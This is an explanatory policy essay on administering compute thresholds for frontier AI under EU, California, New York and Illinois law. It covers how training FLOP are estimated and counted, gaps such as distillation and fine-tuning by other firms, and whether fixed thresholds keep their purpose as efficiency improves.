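# Enforcing compute thresholds and nonproliferation rules for frontier AI

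## What the rules say and what it takes to administer them

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation, and a developer that uses more than that amount to train an AI model takes on legal duties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a threshold, and a bill in the US Congress would add a national one. Most of these duties require disclosure, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting a serious incident. They apply to the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known in the American statutes as "frontier models".

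Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, is a more ambitious policy than compute thresholds. It aims to prevent the spread of AI systems that people could misuse for catastrophic harm. The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* is a prominent statement of this approach. Both policies are difficult to administer because officials have to know who is training which systems.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, argues that decentralised training (training one model on hardware in multiple locations) and other technical changes will undo compute thresholds, and that laws should regulate large AI companies instead. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that nonproliferation is a poor long-term answer to misuse because any given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach.

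### What a FLOP is

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these steps during training. The American statutes count "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to whole-number arithmetic would not take a developer outside their scope.

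Chip makers advertise a different quantity, FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a week would take roughly 530,000 such chips running at the same speed.

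Published texts confuse total operations with operations per second. An analysis of California's 2025 law, SB 53, from the California Legislature includes a statement that describes FLOPs as "a measure of computational power", and the statute itself refers to a "quantity of computing power". In ordinary technical use, power is a rate. If the law's threshold were applied as a rate, it would cover nobody, because a cluster capable of 10^26 operations *per second* would need about 320 billion A100s. Some rules do use speed deliberately. Heim and Koessler note that the US executive order of 2023 also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, whatever their owners ran on them. That hardware threshold describes equipment, not a finished model.

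### Estimating the total

A developer can estimate training compute from two figures that it settles before it starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, build the estimate up in steps. To make a prediction, the computer performs about two operations per parameter for each token. To work out how each parameter should change, it performs about twice as many again, which is four. The sum is six operations per parameter per token:

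C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters (10^10) trained on 1 trillion tokens (10^12) uses 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22, FLOP. That is about 1/170 of the European threshold of 10^25 and about 1/1,700 of the American figure of 10^26.

The formula leaves out some operations, notably those whose number grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. For models that use only part of their network on each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

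Someone who knows the machines but not the model can instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved in practice, typically 20 to 60%. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip near 10^15 FLOP per second and report that xAI's Memphis cluster reached 100,000 of them in July 2024. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. Neither formula settles the more contentious question of which operations to count.

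Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, falls short of the 10^26 threshold by less than a factor of three. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is therefore wrong to put the threshold several orders of magnitude above the current generation of models. It also concludes that no model meets the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note on the 2026 Illinois act, counts "a handful" of models already above it and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

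### The rules in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the 10^26 threshold in state law mirrors the one in the order.

The version of California's SB 1047 described in a State Assembly analysis would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computation cost more than $100 million at market rates. It would also have covered models that developers made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune (further train) a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at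 frontier AI safety. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost test.

New York went through a similar revision. Its RAISE Act originally had the $100 million test too (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that its broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original article with one close to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier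 AI*). The earlier, engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California and New York do.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government of training plans; report how the developer secures the trained parameters; share results of adversarial testing | No longer in force: President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Heim and Koessler |
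| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | In application since 2 August 2025 | Erben and colleagues |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost, or fine-tuning above a lower limit | Safety duties that never took effect | Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | California State Assembly |
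| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
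| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to New York's, with a yearly independent audit of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 in the engrossed text | Illinois General Assembly |

The European threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal effect. A model that crosses 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but the Act also lets regulators classify models below the threshold as systemic risks. In the three states, the count is part of the definition, so a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law and one just above 10^26 is inside, regardless of how capable or harmful either is.

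The states also sort developers by revenue. Any frontier developer has to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but only a large one, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, has to write a safety framework. In California and New York, the civil fines for breaking these reporting and publication rules apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 operations but fell below the revenue cutoff would therefore have duties but not face those fines. What the rules require of a developer, and whether it can be fined, already depend partly on revenue, though people usually credit the compute threshold.

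Federal law could still preempt, or displace, state AI laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts of the past year: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of them a statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

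That clause has changed since October. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not yet the full text, of a rewrite that would preserve state laws that are more protective (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats will hold both chambers in the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress anyway (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms. But the FRONTIER Act also covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations, so if it passed, a federal agency would face the same counting problem the states have now.

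### Why legislators chose compute

A legislature that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to pick them out before anyone has tested them. In Heim and Koessler's comparison of possible measures, direct estimates of risk and tests of a model's capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but they are much harder to carry out, and the tests need a trained model. The number of users is unknown until release. Training compute is a simple count that a developer can work out in advance from its own plans. Erben and colleagues infer, from public information they acknowledge is limited, that a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the main training run that the model will cross the threshold. The state definitions use this advance knowledge by treating a company as a frontier developer once it has begun a training run that it *intends* to take past 10^26.

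Compute also costs money, so a compute threshold helps a legislature that wants to exempt small firms. The findings in SB 53 state that aim, and the law's supporters described the companies above the threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

None of this would matter if the count had no connection with what models can do. The evidence for a connection comes from scaling laws, the regular relationship between training compute and a model's prediction error. Erben and colleagues cite Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs reached lower error. The link weakens as one moves from prediction error towards danger. Compute is some guide to average scores across many tests but a poor one to any single skill, and the skills that worry legislators, such as help with a biological weapon, are single skills. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI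 Governance* gives an example from the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, where arithmetic scores stayed close to zero in smaller versions and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. (Some researchers think that such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.)

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler, who discuss her criticism at length, reply that a threshold only has to work as a first filter, with closer examination deciding which precautions a model needs. The law journal article and the Joint Research Centre report take the same view, although Heim is also an author of the report. The reply is fairly convincing for models above the threshold, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork and testing for a harmless developer. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold,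 which the filter misses. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

### Four questions about administrability

Administrability is how well officials and regulated firms can apply a rule. A motorway speed limit is easy to apply because everyone agrees what speed is, radar guns can measure it, police can see the road, and a given speed is about as dangerous this year as last. A rule about AI training can be judged on the same four points.

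1. Can lawmakers define the quantity? A developer and a regulator who read the same statute should include the same operations. There is still no standard method, according to both Heim and Koessler and the Joint Research Centre report.
2. Can developers measure it? They need records good enough to place a model on one side of the threshold or the other, preferably before training begins.
3. Can officials detect a breach? This covers a developer that reports a false total and also one that never reports a training run at all.
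4. Does the rule keep its purpose over time? The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and developers also learned to get more out of each operation. A fixed number therefore comes to cover a different set of models.

California has written much the same checks into law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53 to keep them focused on developers at the frontier. It must consider whether a company can tell early on if the law covers it, how complicated that judgement is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

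A company that follows its own training plan may know its total training compute to within a few per cent while nobody outside can check the figure. SB 53 allows this. Its transparency report has to list a model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute, so the company can keep private the figure that determines whether the law applies.

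## What counts as training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the European threshold. The developer then improves the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If this takes 20% as much computation as the first stage, it adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.08 × 10^25, which is 8% above the threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission only if the second stage counts toward the total.

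### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Developers call the first stage pretraining and the later ones post-training. For some years the distinction hardly mattered to regulators. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recall in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the standard view once put roughly 99% of training compute in pretraining. Llama 3.1 fits that description. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning it on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pretraining compute.

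In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They pointed out that scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pretraining compute, and that no such evidence supports a total that includes later stages. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Counting it would also require continual measurement, because developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

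The point about size is now weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many expected the share to grow. Erben and colleagues put it at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and say they probably would not have foreseen this a year earlier. Their report, unlike Heim's earlier paper, recommends counting post-training by default. These figures are rough because most developers do not publish how they divide their compute.

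Heim and Koessler also cite research in which post-training improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. A compute count that leaves out post-training ignores this gain, and even one that includes it rises by only a few per cent.

### The hard cases

Ball and Ramakrishnan list other operations that a statute would have to classify. Developers use computation to generate synthetic data, which is training data written by models. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier saved copy. A future model might keep learning while people use it, or a covered model might design a more efficient successor that needs far less compute. They argue that each case raises questions with several defensible answers, and that legislators would have to choose clearly among them while the methods keep changing.

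Eleven days after their paper appeared, the European Commission (2025) published its own answers in the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind developers or the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under their general rule, a developer counts "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines the total in a single sentence, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an existing model. Both rules therefore give the model in the example a total of 1.08 × 10^25. They differ on almost everything else, largely because the Californian sentence leaves so much unspecified.

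**Synthetic data.** Under the Commission's rule, a developer counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. Data that anyone can download is exempt, because it may be impossible to distinguish from the rest of the public internet. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. Developers generate it before the "original training run", so on a literal reading it does not count, although the word "include" makes this arguable.

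Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission, propose a different test, under which a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply the test to Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Most of that material could help train some other model, so Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to make it. The Commission would count that compute unless AllenAI had made the data public.

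The test gives the opposite result for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, roughly 500 times less. The moves were useful mainly to the version of the system that had just played them, so Erben and colleagues count the compute used for play as well as for training. Language models that learn by attempting problems similarly use compute both to make attempts and to learn from them. A definition that counts only the arithmetic used to update parameters could miss most of the compute.

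The Commission exempts compute used for exploratory research and for failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. It has no explicit rule for a training run that crashes and repeats a stretch of training. Its general rule suggests leaving out the lost stretch, since it contributed nothing to the finished model, but a developer that estimates its total from chips and running time will include that stretch unless it corrects for it. SB 53 is no clearer about how to count such runs.

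**Learning in use.** The European texts differ on whether compute spent after release counts. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act describes the total as computation spent on improving the model "prior to deployment". The guidelines treat everything the developer does after the start of pretraining as part of one model's life, and tell developers to monitor the total throughout. If the monitoring rule prevails, the example model, released after pretraining at 9 × 10^24 and then updated each week with a further 1% of that compute, would cross the threshold in its twelfth week on the market. In California, the dispute would be over whether a weekly update is "material".

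**Models designed by other models.** The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to a better training technique. As worded, this exclusion does not cover lessons that an AI system learns and applies itself, so the general rule might count the computation behind automated research. However, no text sets out how to divide that computation among all the models that benefit. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether, if one model designs a second and the second designs a third, the third inherits the first one's compute too. Neither rule specifies how far back a developer would have to trace a model's ancestry.

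The table starts from the example's 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and adds one item at a time. Multiplying every total by ten gives the corresponding example for the American threshold.

| Item added to pretraining | Total if it counts | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 × 10^24 | Count pretraining | Count pretraining |
| Reinforcement learning equal to 20% of pretraining | 1.08 × 10^25 | Count | Count |
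| Generating 10 trillion synthetic tokens with a model of the same size and keeping 1 trillion | 1.10 × 10^25 | Count, unless the data is public | No explicit rule |
| Repeating 12% of pretraining after a crash | 1.01 × 10^25 | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Calculating intermediate results twice to save memory | 1.20 × 10^25 | Leave out | No explicit rule |
| Merging in a second model of the same size | 1.80 × 10^25 | Count | No explicit rule |
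| Training a larger "parent" model, at 5 × 10^25, to teach this one | 5.90 × 10^25 | Leave out | No explicit rule |

Every item in the table is enough to put the model over the threshold. The last, distillation, has the largest effect. It trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, but counts the compute used to produce its outputs if those outputs are not public. This reasonably avoids counting the same training run many times, but it also lets a developer use far more than 10^25 FLOP on one model and pass much of the resulting ability to another whose own total is well below the threshold.

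### Fine-tuning by another company

The Commission did not want each of the many companies that adapt someone else's model to take on a developer's duties, so its guidelines set a relative test. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, the Act's word for the responsible developer, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too. SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25, which was also close to a third of its main threshold.

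The relative test leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose the first company releases the example model after pretraining, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second used only 22% of the original compute, so under the ordinary test neither has to notify the Commission. If the first company had done all the training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

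A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, that is a third of 10^23, the Commission's guide figure for calling a model "general-purpose". Oddly, the second company would therefore become a provider only if it did not know how much compute went into the original. The Commission calls the one-third test "indicative" and expects few modifications to meet it for now, so officials could probably handle such a case individually.

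SB 53 has no such fraction. Suppose a start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The result appears to meet the definition of a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But a frontier *developer* is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, which most naturally means computing power the start-up uses itself. On that reading, the start-up has no duties. A court could plausibly read the cross-reference between the two definitions differently, however, and count the original run toward the start-up's total.

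### How exact the measurement has to be

A developer in Europe estimates its total training compute before pretraining begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer keeps monitoring its compute. It may use any estimation method that it believes to be accurate within 30%. With an honest estimate of 9.0 × 10^24, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

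Differences between estimation methods can use up most of that allowance. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, each with one based on the model's design and one based on its hardware, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the hardware figure for the example's pretraining were 1.4 times the design figure, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25, so the model would be over the threshold before any reinforcement learning. The Commission did not adopt this suggestion and lets developers choose which method to use.

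Another of their suggestions could lower the count instead. To save paperwork, developers could leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if together they used less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asked for them. Reinforcement learning is 16.7% of the example's total, so leaving it out would bring the count back to 9 × 10^24.

Heim and Koessler consider the fine details of measurement unimportant because the largest training runs grow so fast. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 20% difference in the count equals less than two months of growth, and a 1.4-fold difference equals about three. The choice of counting method therefore matters little for a company scaling that fast, because its next model will exceed the threshold under either count.

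What counts as training compute matters much more to a company that wants to stay just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to exploit the definitions and regulators to respond with audits, which would burden both and do little for safety. Developers can already lower their European total by publishing a synthetic data set, which excludes the compute used to generate it, or by having a model learn from a parent model instead of training for longer. It is unknown whether anyone has done either to avoid the threshold. The Commission's guidelines answer most of the questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan posed, which weakens the stronger versions of their argument. But the Commission also warns, in line with their argument, that its list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

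### Computation after training

Even a perfect count of training compute would omit inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from the example model takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer is often better but takes about 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times more. A billion such answers would use 10^25 FLOP, as much as the European threshold for training compute.

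OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this a practical problem for legislators. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering, and its results improved with the time it had to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that inference compute and reasoning techniques were, at least when they wrote, likely to contribute as much as training compute to what frontier models could do. (Their paper, incidentally, describes SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, the same slip as in the Californian documents.)

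Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that OpenAI released alongside it. It outperformed many frontier models in math and coding, and coding ability is directly relevant to cyberattacks. They think o1 itself might or might not have met SB 1047's definition, but o1-mini "almost certainly" would not have. A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in math and coding. The training compute of these models is not known, so the claim is based on their size, but that inference would have to be far off for a model of this kind to exceed 10^26 operations.

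The example has limits. Being good at mathematics and coding does not make a model capable of catastrophic harm, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest only that such models "may well have somewhat dangerous capabilities". The example also involves a company that was training much larger models at the same time.

A year after o1, the same thing seems to have happened with a flagship model. Epoch AI, the research group whose data Erben and colleagues use, concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. This outside estimate does not show that GPT-5 fell below any legal threshold, but a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would probably have put the newer and more capable one second. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the strongest models of the next few years will probably exceed today's thresholds. In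 their view, the thresholds will then have the opposite problem of covering too many models to help officials decide which ones deserve attention.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they want it used only as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, adds that there must be a way to update the threshold. Medical screening works similarly, in that a cheap test may be wrong fairly often and still be worth having if a better test follows.

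Under the European system, a developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold can use test results or forecasts to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its own safety measures, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. This seems a workable but slow way to exempt models that the threshold catches by mistake.

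A model that the filter misses is harder to deal with, because nothing prompts anyone to look at it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and leave these partly to other regulation. In the EU, the Commission can also classify models that fall below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. That would work for something like o1-mini, a well-known product whose abilities outsiders could test within days. But the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer, so regulators lose the early notice that made training compute attractive. Officials would be relying on capability tests, which the threshold was meant to spare them at this stage.

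Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That makes sense for an office with few staff, but models between the current threshold and 10^26 would then be covered only if the Commission noticed them.

SB 53 provides no such route, because no official can designate a particular model and the law's yearly review can lead only to a recommendation, which the legislature would have to enact. A company such as OpenAI remains a frontier developer because of its larger models, but its duties to publish a transparency report and disclose critical incidents apply only to its frontier models. For smaller models, the statute only "encourages" incident reports. A start-up whose single model resembled o1-mini would have no duties under the law. The threshold can be defended as a first filter where a second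 test exists for the models it lets through, but California has no second test.

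## Why a fixed threshold stops matching its purpose

A first filter works only while its threshold is in roughly the right place. In autumn 2024 Dean Ball argued that no place stays right for long. He made the case in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and it has two premises:

1. Computation gets cheaper. A fixed threshold therefore covers more of the industry each year and eventually reaches start-ups, so legislators have to raise it.
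2. Developers learn to get more out of each operation. Smaller training runs come to match yesterday's frontier models, so a higher threshold lets through abilities that legislators once wanted to cover.

If both are true, no single number stays right. Ball objected to building lasting rules on a threshold, especially rules that impose costs. But he thought the threshold in President Biden's executive order was a plausible way to get four large companies to talk to the government about their plans.

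Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, had made a broader criticism that July in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also noted that no deployed model then met the criteria in the executive order, so the order depended on a belief about future models. That changed in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP. Her broader point is close to Ball's second premise and is still in dispute.

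### How many models a fixed threshold covers

The number of models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later, according to Epoch AI data that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used for a forecast. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold and could not rule out another 22. It inferred many of the models' compute totals from test scores. Where it could check this method against known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

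Ball's first premise is about companies, and the 33 models come from only 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. But the list also includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The European legislators probably did not have Aramco in mind when they set the threshold.

To forecast the count, Kumar and Manning first project the total computation available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. Then they draw models at random until the share is used up, and repeat this 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

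| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two counts are running totals, so they could only go up, but the yearly additions also grow. The medians imply about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

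Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, but they use the same database, which leaves out many smaller models. Kumar and Manning also report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker support than they suggest because they fitted the method to data that included those years. I trust the direction of these forecasts much more than the numbers.

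Cheaper computation explains only part of the increase. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year while spending on its hardware grows threefold. The remaining factor of about 1.5 a year comes from cheaper hardware and longer training together. Even if all of it came from lower prices, a run that costs $100 million now would still cost about $44 million in two years and $13 million in five. A start-up whose budget stays the same will take a long time to reach the threshold. Even after it does, the $500 million revenue cutoff in the American states would spare it most of the duties. Ball's first premise holds well for models, but it is less urgent for small firms than the model counts suggest, because companies are crossing the threshold mainly by spending more.

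### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

The second premise depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their estimate draws on more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, and its 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

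Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain at about sixfold a year, with large uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, estimated an even higher figure.

These differences matter because the gains compound. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, a developer needs about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that ability after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If training becomes 6 times as efficient each year, the developer needs about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years.

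| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Almost 4 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 15 months |

At any of these rates, a later model with the same ability falls below the American threshold almost at once, because the first model only just reached it. The rate determines how far below the threshold later models can fall.

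Ball's example implies an even faster rate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and he reports that 18 months later some models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. If such a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it used 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 7.2 × 10^23, FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, about 29 times as much, so the compute needed to match it on those benchmarks would have fallen more than ninefold a year. That probably overstates the general trend. A small model can match a large one on a few tests and still be worse at most other things, and it may have learned partly from the outputs of larger models, whose training compute this comparison leaves out.

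A yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of them, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to developers replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from dividing compute better between larger models and more data. In very small models, comparable to transformers trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested there together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. If this is right, efficiency stays fairly flat for long periods and then jumps, and large models benefit much more than small ones. A regulator who adjusted a threshold by a fixed percentage each year would set it wrong most of the time, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

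The leading companies may still stay above the thresholds. Erben and colleagues observe that developers have tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of cutting their spending, and that training compute still seems to grow faster than efficiency. The second premise mostly concerns the companies that follow, which can reach the same ability a year or two later with a training run below the threshold.

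### Raising the threshold to follow the frontier

Ball's two premises are a problem only for a legislature that wants both to watch the most advanced models, whatever they can do, and to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. A regulator has to raise the threshold as training runs grow to meet the first aim, but lower it as efficiency improves to meet the second. If a small model turns out to have an older ability, that matters only for the second aim. Helen Toner makes a similar distinction in her argument about nonproliferation.

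The European definition belongs to the first kind, because "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds only in this way. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the best case I know of for this approach. Regulators would set the threshold just below the next generation of models, test everything above it for dangerous abilities, and raise it if they found nothing. Frontier models tend to arrive in waves of similar size, which makes a gap between generations easier to find. Testing every new model directly would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and only large companies could afford the evaluations.

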